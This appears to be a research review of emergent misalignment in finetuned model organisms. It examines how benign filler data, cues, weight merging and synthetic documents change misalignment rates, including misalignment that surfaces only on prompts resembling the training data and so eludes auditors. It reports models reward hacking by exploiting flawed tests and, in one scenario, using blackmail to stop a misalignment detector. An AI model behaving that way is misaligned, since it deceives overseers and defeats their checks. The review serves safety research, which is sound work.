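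The type of harmful data matters at least as much as the amount of benign data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Chua and colleagues, who found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training it on insecure code, but a rate of about 42% after training it on bad medical advice. Turner's organisms were also trained on bad advice, and they misbehaved far more often than earlier open models trained on insecure code. The failed replications are therefore mostly evidence about insecure code, and much weaker evidence about the organisms that researchers now tend to use.

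Insecure code also has a weaker effect than it first appears, because training on secure code produces some misalignment too. Kaczér and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time before training, 1.3% after training on secure code, and 4.0% after training on insecure code.

### Replacing harmful examples with correct ones

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) varied the share of harmful data while keeping the training set at 6,000 examples. It mixed secure code with insecure code, or correct health advice with subtly incorrect advice, and then tested GPT-4o on 44 of Betley's questions with a stricter grader.

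With code, misalignment appeared when 75% of the examples were insecure, and even then it was mild. With health advice, 25% wrong answers were enough to cause it. The researchers warn that 25% is not a safe limit, since data-poisoning studies have changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data.

Because the total was fixed, adding correct examples also removed harmful ones. The health mixture with 25% incorrect advice contained only 1,500 harmful examples, and a half-and-half code mixture contained 3,000. The smaller number of harmful examples could matter a lot, because Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learn to write insecure code well before they become broadly misaligned. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came after 8 of 40 training steps, or about 1,000 examples, when the model had learnt at least 93% of the task. A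 model trained on a mixture might therefore stay aligned because it has seen too few harmful examples, regardless of what the other examples contain. Training GPT-4o on 3,000 insecure examples alone would show how much of the protection comes from the secure code.

The OpenAI team also used a sparse autoencoder to find features in GPT-4o's activations that became more active after harmful finetuning, then tested which of these could change the model's behaviour. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better.

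This feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training data (300 examples) was harmful, even though the model still gave no misaligned answers on the main test. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI suggest using the feature as an early warning. It probably rises early because making it more active, with no other change to the model, lowers the loss on incorrect advice. Training on even a few wrong answers would then increase its activation, long before the increase is large enough to change what the model writes. An organism trained on a little harmful data can therefore differ internally from one trained on none, even if both score zero on the main test.

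When the same team finetuned GPT-4o on harmless human-written datasets, the model became slightly incoherent and mildly misaligned within five to ten steps. A model trained with such data as filler could therefore pick up some misalignment from the filler.

### Correct examples at the end of training

The position of the benign data also matters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that further training on 120 secure code examples brought the misalignment of the model finetuned on 6,000 insecure examples to 0%. The mixture with 25% secure code still produced a mildly misaligned model, even though it contained 1,500 secure examples. In a mixture, the harmful examples continue to train the model towards misalignment, whereas no harmful examples follow benign data placed at the end of training to reverse its effect. Two organisms trained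 on identical data could thus behave very differently if one was trained on its filler last.

Correct health advice worked almost as well as secure code in this experiment, leaving 0.5% misaligned answers after 35 steps. But the model given health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code. Its toxic-persona feature also became less active but stayed above its original level. The researchers suggest that benign data from the same domain does more to reverse the original finetuning, while data from another domain mainly suppresses the broad misbehaviour.

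### Adding general conversations

Kaczér and colleagues kept all 5,400 harmful examples and added benign ones, so a reduction in harmful data cannot explain their results. The benign examples came from the harmless part of WildGuardMix, a collection of mostly synthetic conversations that other researchers built for safety research. They added between 1% and 50% as many benign conversations as harmful examples, or about 54 to 2,700.

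The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned or incoherent answers to general questions after training on bad medical advice. The selected examples are those that misaligned models predict unusually badly.

| Benign data added | Misaligned, random | Misaligned, selected | Incoherent, random | Incoherent, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 19.8% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
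| 1% | 12.7% | 11.8% | 12.4% | 11.5% |
| 5% | 4.4% | 1.5% | 13.3% | 10.6% |
| 20% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 28.3% | 14.2% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 29.6% | 12.1% |

Even 54 random conversations cut the rate of emergent misalignment by about a third. The intended behaviour hardly changed, with harmful answers to medical questions staying at 51% to 52% however much benign data was added. Training on bad legal and security advice gave similar results.

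Random filler made many more answers incoherent at the higher doses. The judge never counts an incoherent answer as misaligned, so a rise in incoherence can lower the misalignment rate by itself. That effect is small here, because with 50% random data about 70% of the answers were still coherent, and only 0.7% of those were misaligned.

The incoherence probably came from the source of the replies. When the original model answered prompts from the same collection, making the filler on-policy, the 5% dose suppressed misalignment about as well as the ready-made replies did (4.5% against 4.4%). At the 20% dose, only 12.7% of answers were incoherent, compared with 28.3% for the ready-made replies. An organism trained on other models' replies may therefore have a fault that comes from neither the harmful data nor the filler's topics.

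A 32-billion-parameter model started with more misalignment than the smaller model and needed more benign data to suppress it. After training on bad medical advice, it gave 35.4% misaligned answers. This fell to 26.8% with 1% random benign data, 11.3% with 5% and 3.2% with 20%. Selected examples had a less consistent advantage over random ones than in the smaller model. At 5%, selection lowered the rate for medical advice from 11.3% to 7.9%, but it didn't help with legal advice, where the rate was 4.0% with selected data and 3.2% with random data. Most of these scores come from single training runs, so differences of about a percentage point may be noise.

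Kaczér's team also checked whether the filler would stop a model from learning something unusual but harmless. They taught the 7-billion-parameter model algebra with addition and multiplication swapped. It answered 30.0% of test problems correctly without filler, 28.5% with 5% random filler and 36.1% with selected filler. A KL penalty prevented it from learning the task at all. Filler also had little effect when models were trained to answer questions in Faroese, or to do school mathematics by reinforcement learning. This is useful for building model organisms, because researchers often want to plant behaviour that the original model would almost never show.

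### When general chat hardly helped

Minder and colleagues got a very different result with another source of general chat. In an appendix to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, they retrained organisms on bad financial, medical and sports advice, with and without UltraChat conversations. The filler slightly reduced misalignment for some kinds of advice but did not eliminate it. The kind of harmful advice mattered far more. Financial advice produced the most misalignment and medical advice the least. Answers were about equally coherent with and without filler, so a loss of coherence was not hiding the effect.

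They conclude that emergent misalignment is more than an artefact of training only on harmful data. This is a fair conclusion for their mixture, but Kaczér's results show that it does not hold for every kind of filler.

The disagreement is hard to resolve because the appendix does not give the mixing ratio. The weak effect could come from using very little UltraChat, though Kaczér's team saw a clear reduction with only 1% benign data. It could also come from the content of the conversations. WildGuardMix comes from safety research, and its harmless part includes some refusals, which misaligned models predict especially badly. UltraChat consists of everyday conversations, and a misaligned model may predict many of these almost as well as an aligned one, in which case training on them would do little to discourage misalignment. Researchers could check this without training new organisms by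 measuring how well aligned and misaligned models predict each dataset.

It is also not clear how much the harmful domain matters. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used the same procedure to generate incorrect advice in eight domains, and all eight produced similar amounts of misalignment. They attribute the weaker effect of insecure code to how the data was produced, not to its subject. The differences among financial, medical and sports advice could have a similar cause.

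### Diluting the weights instead of the data

Researchers can also dilute an organism after training. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, combined the low-rank adapter of a misaligned model with an adapter from an unrelated, benign task:

$$\Delta W(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\Delta W_{\text{harmful}}+\lambda\,\Delta W_{\text{benign}}$$

Each $\Delta W$ is an adapter's change to the original weights, and $\lambda$ is the share of the benign adapter. They scaled the benign adapter to the same size as the harmful one, so that a given $\lambda$ means a similar amount of dilution for every benign adapter. They then measured how much of the model's original misalignment remained, on general questions and on questions in the harmful domain.

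Broad misalignment faded before the narrow behaviour that each organism was trained on. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on bad medical advice, a merge with $\lambda=0.4$ kept 10% of the broad misalignment but 37% of the harmful medical behaviour. Across four organisms and seven values of $\lambda$, the narrow behaviour survived significantly better in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the broad misalignment in none. Most of the other six comparisons were at the ends of the $\lambda$ range, where the merge had either barely changed the model or removed both behaviours.

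The second adapter's training mattered more than the merging itself. When Zhou and Rodolà merged the medical adapter in equal shares with one trained on risky financial advice, the Qwen model kept 95% of the expected broad misalignment, compared with 1% when they used the benign adapter instead.

The harmful adapter itself seems to determine the order in which the behaviours fade. When the researchers deleted random parts of it, without using a second adapter, the narrow behaviour again survived better than broad misalignment in all 30 comparisons. They conclude that an adapter stores the narrow behaviour more redundantly. Similarly, in the OpenAI mixtures, insecure code began to appear at slightly lower shares of harmful data than broad misalignment did.

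Merging is still a poor substitute for an experiment with filler. It combines two finished sets of changes, so the model cannot learn to distinguish medical questions from other ones, as it can when trained on a mixture. Kaczér's filler left the harmful medical behaviour intact, whereas merging weakened it. Zhou and Rodolà warn that a merged model can look safer than it is, because it may still give harmful medical advice even if tests on general questions find nothing wrong. This warning applies more strongly to an organism trained with filler, because its narrow behaviour may not have weakened at all.

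### Does the domain of the benign data matter?

The domain of the benign data probably matters. GPT-4o still became misaligned when trained on three correct health answers for every wrong one. Adding one general conversation for every twenty bad medical answers reduced broad misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by almost four fifths. Kaczér and colleagues make this comparison and conclude that general benign data works better than benign data from the same domain as the harmful data. But the two experiments used different models, harmful answers, questions and graders, so the comparison is only suggestive.

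A plausible reason for such a difference is that correct answers from the same domain compete directly with the target behaviour, whereas general chat leaves the medical answers alone and penalises misbehaviour on other subjects. If a quarter of the health answers in the training set are wrong and nothing in the questions shows which, the model fits the data best by giving a wrong answer about a quarter of the time. The correct health answers don't train the model on other subjects, where the same tendency to misbehave some of the time may carry over.

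Soligo and colleagues' result does not fit this account well. They suppressed emergent misalignment only when the training data contained twelve times as much good advice from other specialist domains as bad medical advice. General chat may work in smaller amounts simply because it is more like the test questions.

A direct test would take little extra work, because Kaczér's team already has 6,000 good medical answers, which they used to train an aligned model for comparison. They could add 5% of these to the bad medical advice in place of the general conversations and ask the model the same questions. If the broad misalignment stayed near 20%, the domain of the filler would be the most likely explanation.

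### Reading a misalignment rate without knowing the filler

Until researchers know more about such effects, they can infer little about the harmful data from a single misalignment rate unless they also know the filler. Two of Kaczér's 7-billion-parameter organisms had misleadingly similar rates. One was trained on insecure code without filler, and 4.0% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. The other was trained on bad medical advice with 5% random chat, and its rate was 4.4%. They also showed their intended behaviour about equally often, in 51.6% and 52.0% of answers in their own domains.

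Without filler, the medical organism's rate was 19.8%, about five times that of the code organism. Someone who saw only the rates with filler would wrongly conclude that bad medical advice and insecure code generalise equally weakly.

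## Does benign data remove misalignment or confine it to certain prompts?

Benign data usually does some of each. In the main experiments on this question, it almost eliminated misaligned answers to ordinary questions but left many on prompts that resembled the harmful training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. The misbehaviour that these prompts trigger still goes beyond what the model was trained to do. For example, a model trained on insecure code may endorse extreme views or give dangerous advice when a question merely looks like a coding task.

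### Poisonous recipes that all contain fish

In their first experiment, Dubiński and colleagues generated recipes for 3,000 fish and seafood dishes and 3,000 other dishes. Every fish or seafood recipe included something dangerous, such as oleander leaves on baked cod, and the others were safe. They finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. Then they asked the models Betley's eight general questions, both in their original wording and in a version that mentioned fish or the sea.

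GPT-4o fine-tuned on data with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the original questions. But it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time when asked to choose historical guests for a seafood dinner. It also matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, whereas Betley's team had found lower scores in broadly misaligned models.

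The main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions at any ratio, but the appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several of them even with 10% poisonous recipes. The fish therefore confined only part of GPT-4.1's misbehaviour.

### Insecure code among ordinary conversations

In the second experiment, the harmful and benign data differed in form as well as in subject. The harmful data was Betley's insecure code. The benign data paired prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of conversations with an AI assistant, with new replies written by GPT-4.1. Dubiński and colleagues asked the eight questions with and without a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

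| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, all mixtures up to 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| With the coding prompt, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| With the coding prompt, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers even with the coding prompt, so the prompt alone does not cause them.

Making chat 10% of the training data was enough to bring GPT-4o's misalignment rate on the ordinary questions from Betley's 20% to close to zero. But under the coding prompt, increasing the chat from 10% to 80% lowered the rate by less than three percentage points for GPT-4o and by twelve for GPT-4.1. Some misalignment remained under this prompt even when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

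Other cues also raised the rate, including putting the question inside the code of a web application and asking for the answer as the value of a variable. A note that the user was a professional Python programmer had a more moderate effect.

The researchers found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, first with insecure code and then with bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain the answer as if to a complete beginner. An auditor who did not know the training data would be unlikely to try that.

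Results also differ widely between questions, which the averages don't show. When a user offered to grant GPT-4o one wish, misaligned answers under the coding prompt were most frequent at an intermediate share of insecure code and became rarer as the share rose further. The researchers trained six models each at 20%, 50% and 90% insecure code, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap, so the pattern is probably not noise. Someone who tested only this question could conclude that adding harmful data made the model safer.

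### Benign training after the harmful training

In the third experiment, the researchers finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 first on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of the benign conversations. A developer might take this second step after discovering that a model had become misaligned. More benign training reduced the misalignment both with and without the coding prompt.

After training on 10,000 conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three models, so 0.41% is roughly ten answers out of 2,400. One of the models they examined in detail gave misaligned answers to only two of the eight questions. For GPT-4o, the training came much closer to removing the misalignment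 than to hiding it. The 0.41% is also far below the 22.3% that remained when chat made up 80% of a mixture, which fits OpenAI's finding that benign data reduces misalignment more when it comes at the end of training.

GPT-4.1 also remained misaligned under the coding prompt after 10,000 conversations, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did after about 43,000. The pattern was the same with Alpaca, another public set of instructions, in place of HH-RLHF.

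More misalignment remained after a more realistic training process. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose models became misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. Later safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

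### Why filler that looks different leaves a condition behind

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can lower its loss on harmful data either by changing its general tendencies or by learning tendencies tied to features of the prompt, such as a code template. Benign data discourages the general change but does not necessarily affect the tendencies tied to the prompt.

A short calculation shows when the amount of benign data matters. Let $p$ be the share of the training set that is harmful. Suppose that a feature of the prompt, such as a mention of fish, occurs in a fraction $a$ of the harmful examples and a fraction $b$ of the benign ones. Among the training examples with this feature, the harmful share is

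$$h=\frac{p\,a}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b}$$

In the recipe experiment, every harmful recipe involves fish and no benign recipe does, so $a=1$, $b=0$, and $h=1$ for every value of $p$. Adding meat and vegetable recipes lowers $p$, but the training data still contains no safe fish recipes. Insecure code and everyday chat are at least as easy to tell apart, because they differ in vocabulary, format and the type of request. As in the earlier toy model of context detection, a model that can tell them apart does not have to learn a compromise between the two behaviors.

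When the benign data consists of correct answers to the same kind of request, $a=b$ and $h=p$, so the model has no recognisable context to confine the misbehaviour to. OpenAI's mixtures of secure and insecure code were of this kind, and GPT-4o was already mildly misaligned on general questions at 75% insecure code. With chat as the filler, the rate on ordinary questions stayed below 0.4% at 90%. The rate may have been lower only because chat made the misalignment easier to confine, not because it removed more of it. The two teams used different questions and graders, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

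*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) provides a cleaner test of correct answers from the same domain. Epifano finetuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on equal amounts of bad medical advice and UltraChat conversations, and finetuned other versions after either deleting some of the bad answers or replacing them with correct answers to the same questions. Each version trained for the same number of steps. The table gives the average over three runs on 56 general questions, along with the harmful share of the medical examples, which is $h$ when the feature is a medical question.

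| Change to the bad medical answers | Harmful share of medical examples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 28.5% |
| A quarter deleted | 100% | 26.8% |
| A quarter corrected | about 75% | 19.5% |
| Half deleted | 100% | 26.3% |
| Half corrected | about 50% | 14.1% |

The misalignment rate follows $h$ fairly closely. Correcting half of the bad answers halved the rate, while deleting half barely changed it, even though both left the same number of harmful examples. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers and adding correct answers to *other* medical questions gave a rate of 23.1%, a smaller improvement than correcting the original questions. These rates come from general questions, so they don't measure how the models respond to a medical cue. Correcting the data also made the models give better medical advice, a drawback for researchers who want an organism that reliably gives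 bad advice.

Epifano's model was also heavily misaligned on general questions, even though half of its training data was ordinary chat. When filler looks different from the target data, a model can learn to be misaligned only on prompts that resemble the target data, but it does not always do so.

### Putting the cue into the benign data

*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) tested the explanation by showing a model the harmful context together with good answers. They finetuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice. As filler, they added 20% as many examples of general chat, similar to those Kaczér and colleagues had earlier used to suppress emergent misalignment.

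As a cue, they put one sentence about the user's situation before a general question. For example, a user might mention changing the company's administrator passwords and then ask how to make a quick buck. For their alternative filler, they kept half of the chat examples and replaced the rest with copies of the half they kept, so the total amount of filler stayed the same. They added a sentence from the finetuning data to each copy, usually at the start, and left the original good answer unchanged.

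| Harmful data | Test | No filler | General chat | Chat with copied sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Ordinary question | 36.0% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Security | With cue | 63.4% | 18.9% | 2.6% |
| Legal | Ordinary question | 37.7% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Legal | With cue | 69.5% | 41.9% | 6.1% |
| Medical | Ordinary question | 34.4% | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| Medical | With cue | 75.3% | 58.2% | 12.8% |

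On ordinary questions, the two kinds of filler seemed to reduce misalignment almost equally well. When the prompt included a cue, general chat left most of the medical misalignment in place, while the copied sentences removed most of it. All the models still gave bad advice more than 90% of the time when asked directly about the harmful domain.

This took few examples in the security data. Only about 360 of the 5,400 harmful prompts opened with a suitable sentence, and 540 benign examples now contained one. By the formula above, the harmful share of examples with such a sentence fell from 100% to about 40%.

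Some cued questions could be read as requests for advice in the harmful domain, and a bad answer to those would be the intended narrow behaviour. Mai and Kaczér therefore used a language model to pick out the clearly general questions. With general chat as filler, 17.0% of answers to these questions were still misaligned for security advice, 35.9% for legal advice and 52.4% for medical advice.

In a control experiment, copies without an added sentence did not help at all, but copies with sentences from everyday conversations achieved about three quarters of the improvement. Most of those sentences presumably had nothing to do with security, law or medicine, so the model may partly have learned to ignore an opening remark and answer the question that follows. Most of the remaining misaligned answers did respond to the remark instead of the question. A low rate of misaligned answers on this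 test therefore does not guarantee good behaviour when the question itself involves the harmful domain.

Mai and Kaczér could reproduce only part of the earlier work in their small model. After training on data that was 20% poisonous fish recipes, the model gave misaligned answers to 5.4% of ordinary questions. This rose to 17.8% when the questions included a sea-related cue and 25.3% when they included a cooking cue. But training on mixtures of insecure code and chat produced almost no misalignment, at most 2.4% even with the coding prompt. The large effects with insecure code may require larger models.

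General safety data can also fail to remove misalignment that is specific to one context. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four models on acceptable advice, such as sharing research data with other scientists. The models then gave bad advice about private data, and their rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. Misalignment on Betley's general questions stayed below 1%. Adding up to four times as much general safety data did not reliably fix the problem, but adding good answers about privacy did.

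### Conditions that arise without filler

Misalignment can become tied to a cue even when the training data contains no benign examples. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three models only on bad medical advice, with an instruction in every prompt to put the reply between start and end tags. The models gave misaligned answers to 12.2% to 22.8% of general questions when the prompt included this instruction, and to at most 1.0% when it didn't. Adding training examples of good medical advice without the instruction hardly changed either rate.

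Saxena's conclusion that mixing plays no role in creating the boundary is reasonable for a conspicuous instruction that appears in every harmful example, but it does not hold for every cue. The models that Mai and Kaczér trained without filler gave misaligned answers to more than a third of ordinary questions, and adding general chat to the training data confined most of that misalignment to prompts with a cue. Saxena's results also varied by subject. After training on risky financial advice, the models still gave misaligned answers 6% to 16% of the time when the prompt lacked the instruction.

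Some of the sensitivity to cues exists without filler. A cue roughly doubled the misalignment of the models trained on bad advice alone, and Betley's GPT-4o went from 20% to 65% misaligned answers when prompts resembled its coding data. In these cases, benign data mostly removed the misalignment that appeared without a cue, which made the misalignment that appeared with one more noticeable.

### One organism, two conclusions

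Two researchers could draw opposite conclusions from the same GPT-4o model, trained on 20% insecure code and 80% chat. One who asked only ordinary questions would find that less than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, and might conclude that mixing in chat removes emergent misalignment. Another who used the coding prompt would find 22.3% and conclude that mixing hides it.

Even the choice of cue can reverse the conclusion. When Mai and Kaczér added general chat to their fish organism's training data, misaligned answers fell to 1.8% with the sea-related cue but only to 10.0% with the cooking cue. Testing only the sea-related cue, the more obvious choice after training on poisonous fish, would suggest that the filler had almost removed the misalignment.

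Prompt differences unrelated to the harmful subject, such as length, can also affect misalignment rates. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) examined why studies disagree about benign data, using Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. No single property of the benign data explained the disagreement. Much of the disagreement came from the standard test questions, which are short. Longer prompts gave substantially different misalignment rates. Some of the conflicting results about general chat may therefore come from how researchers tested their organisms.

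*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and nielsrolf, 2026) describes a similar problem with inoculation prompting, which adds to the training prompts an instruction that makes the bad behaviour expected. Removing the instruction for the test also makes the prompts less like the training data, so a low rate of bad behaviour may partly reflect that difference.

Researchers who build an organism can check whether its misalignment is confined to certain prompts, because they know what the harmful data looks like. They can ask each question alone, with a cue from the harmful data, and with an unrelated sentence of similar length, and run the same prompts on the original model. The cue doesn't have to match a trigger's exact wording. In one of Saxena's models, two paraphrases of the instruction still produced about half as much misalignment as the original instruction.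 The check is much harder for an auditor who has never seen the training data.

### Is confined misalignment still an improvement?

Dubiński and colleagues think that benign data can still be worth using, since it also reduces misalignment on prompts with a cue. How much a user benefits depends on how often such prompts occur. If a share $q$ of prompts contains the cue, the overall misalignment rate is

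$$m=q\,m_{\text{cue}}+(1-q)\,m_{\text{ordinary}}$$

For GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code, $m_{\text{cue}}$ is 22.3% and $m_{\text{ordinary}}$ is close to zero. If one prompt in a hundred contains the cue, about 0.2% of answers will be misaligned, far below the 20% that Betley found on ordinary questions after training without filler. If half of the prompts contain it, as they might for a coding assistant, the rate will be about 11%.

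General chat clearly reduced misalignment on cued prompts for security advice, where the rate fell from 63.4% to 18.9%. The evidence is weaker for medical advice, where the rate fell only from 75.3% to 58.2%. These percentages leave out incoherent answers, and Mai and Kaczér report that about 40% of the cued answers were incoherent in the models trained without filler. If that was also true of the medical model trained without filler, only about 45% of all its cued answers were both coherent and misaligned. The filler may then have made the model more coherent without making it any less likely to give a harmful answer to a prompt with a medical cue.

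A low rate of misalignment on ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence that a defence has removed it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that misalignment also returned under a trigger after a different type of defence, though the paper tested only one setting. It recommends that anyone claiming a fix show that the tendency is gone, not just suppressed. With filler, the most direct evidence would be a low rate on cued prompts that the researchers had not used when choosing the benign data.

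## What happens when synthetic documents are diluted with ordinary text?

Mixing in ordinary text makes an organism less likely to bring up a planted belief where it does not belong, usually without weakening the belief much. There is less evidence that it prevents other side effects. When Jose and Stastny raised the share of web text from 50% to 99%, their organisms were no less misaligned. Other researchers use anywhere from no filler to about 99%, which makes their results hard to compare.

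### Why some researchers add web text and others leave it out

In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) describe a training method without filler. They usually finetuned Claude 3.5 Haiku for one pass over 40,000 synthetic documents. More documents produced stronger belief in every model they tried. The training hardly affected the general abilities of Haiku or Llama 3.3 70B. It reduced GPT-4o-mini's abilities much more, probably because OpenAI's finetuning service accepted only conversations, so the researchers had to present each document as an assistant's reply.

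Slocum and colleagues added web text to keep organisms from mentioning the planted fact too often. Some organisms trained on synthetic documents alone could name the fact when told that they had recently learnt something false. They named it about as often when told that they had learnt something *true*, so they were naming it because it was too salient, not because they had recognised it as false. Adding web text made the fact less salient.

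A second measure worked even better. Slocum and colleagues put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document and left the tag out of the loss. The organism learns that text about the planted fact follows the tag, but doesn't learn to write the tag itself. Web pages have no tag, so the organism can tell the two kinds of text apart. With both the tag and the web text, organisms could hardly ever name the planted fact. When the researchers kept the tag but removed the web text, the fact became more prominent again.

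Neither measure had much effect on how deeply the organisms held the belief. Slocum and colleagues judge depth by whether an organism uses the fact in related tasks, defends it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements. The number of synthetic documents mattered more. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and implausible claims needed more. Cutting the corpus to 8,000 documents therefore weakened the belief. Adding web text to those 8,000 made the fact less prominent and preserved the belief, but the extra training was expensive.

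Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, had the opposite problem. Its researchers report in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* that their model organisms could recall a planted fact when asked, but the fact did not affect their behaviour in the tests where it was supposed to. The researchers therefore dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web text too.

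As a side effect of training, Apollo's gpt-oss-120b ended 2% to 10% of its responses in gibberish, while Kimi K2.5 almost never did. After a reader asked whether leaving out replay data had caused forgetting, Apollo found that some of its organisms had become worse at following instructions and answering knowledge questions. Without matching organisms trained on web text, we can't tell whether filler would have prevented these problems.

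These choices suit their purposes. An auditing test needs a belief that the organism does not mention unprompted, whereas a test of how a belief affects behaviour needs one that the organism uses. But a reader who compares two such studies may mistake the effect of different filler for a difference between beliefs or models.

### A belief that did not protect the model

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether a planted belief could control what a model learns from later training. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the tests that score its work, for example by making a program exit before the tests run. Models that learn to reward hack can become broadly misaligned, as MacDiarmid's did. An inoculation prompt, which describes such hacks as acceptable, can prevent this misalignment.

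Jose and Stastny wanted to replace the prompt with documents, so that the protection would also work in later training they did not control. There was some reason to think this could work, because Hu, Wright and colleagues had found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that training on documents that only discuss reward hacking can make a model reward hack more or less often.

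They generated about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) describing a world where reward hacking helps developers find and repair flaws. They mixed these with an equal number of C4 web pages and finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture, using Slocum's masked tag. They then applied reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The prompt described two ways to cheat, and the models that learnt to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training.

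Before the reinforcement learning, the organism expressed the belief convincingly. It approved of reward hacking when asked directly, applied the belief to related tasks and maintained it in debates. It also rated examples of reward hacking more favourably than the original Llama did, even when Llama was given an inoculation prompt stating that hacking was fine.

Yet the documents did not prevent misalignment. Jose and Stastny averaged ten measures of misalignment into a score from 0 to 1. The four runs with documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without documents. Models trained with the inoculation prompt and no documents learnt to cheat but were about as well aligned as models that had not learnt to.

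The table shows the average score on nine of the ten measures. It leaves out a scenario in which the model learns that a system for detecting misaligned AI is about to start operating, and the model could use blackmail to stop it. In that scenario, the documents alone raised the rate of misaligned responses from about 0 to about 0.9, before any reinforcement learning. The researchers don't know why, and they note that critics consider the scenario unrealistic.

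| Stage | No documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| After learning to reward hack | 0.298 | 0.432 |

The score rose by 0.134 with the documents and by 0.033 without them. When the researchers repaired the tests so that cheating was impossible, reinforcement learning raised the score of the model trained on the documents to only 0.334, so most of the 0.134 increase came from learning to cheat.

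Jose and Stastny argue that documents can create a new association but don't easily override one the model already has, such as the link between reward hacking and bad behaviour. In a further experiment, they used about 19,000 documents to link reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine whether an action is right. After learning to cheat, this model did give more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Both corpora contained equal numbers of synthetic documents and web pages, so the mixing ratio can't explain why only the second worked.

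However, the content of the documents might explain it. The published sample praises AI systems that find loopholes *and report them*, and warns about loopholes that stay hidden. During reinforcement learning, the model was rewarded just for exploiting a loophole, so it could have believed the sample and still regarded its own behaviour as wrong. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about the specific hacks might have worked better.

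The filler may also have contributed to the difference, because the model without documents had not trained on the 56,000 web pages either. Continued training on raw text might weaken a chat model's safety training and leave it more vulnerable to later training. This seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the comparison cannot rule it out.

### Less misalignment with more web text?

Jose and Stastny considered whether a 1:1 mixture contained too little web text. By their account, MacDiarmid's team had earlier used documents linking reward hacking with misalignment, and had to make ordinary text 99% of that corpus to avoid raising misalignment at the outset.

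They therefore trained two more organisms, with web text making up 90% and 99% of the documents. If $N$ is the total number of documents and $f$ is the share of filler, the number of synthetic documents is

$$S=(1-f)N$$

Applying this to the published totals gives the following numbers. The last column assumes that documents in the smaller samples average about 3,500 tokens, as in the full corpus.

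| Share of web text | All documents | Synthetic documents | Web pages | Synthetic tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 112,908 | 56,454 | 56,454 | about 200 million |
| 90% | 112,900 | 11,290 | 101,610 | about 40 million |
| 99% | 149,899 | 1,499 | 148,400 | about 5 million |

Misalignment before reinforcement learning rose slightly as the share of web text grew, and the blackmail scenario again accounted for most of the difference from the original model. Jose and Stastny conclude that too little dilution did not cause the misalignment, and suggest that it may be inherent in planting this belief.

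The result counts against the idea that a 1:1 mixture was too concentrated and that more web text would solve the problem. But the researchers deliberately kept the total amount of training similar, so raising the share of web text also meant using fewer synthetic documents. The corpus with 99% web text had about a thirty-eighth as many synthetic documents as the one with 50%. A fall in misalignment could therefore have come from the higher share of web text or from the smaller number of synthetic documents.

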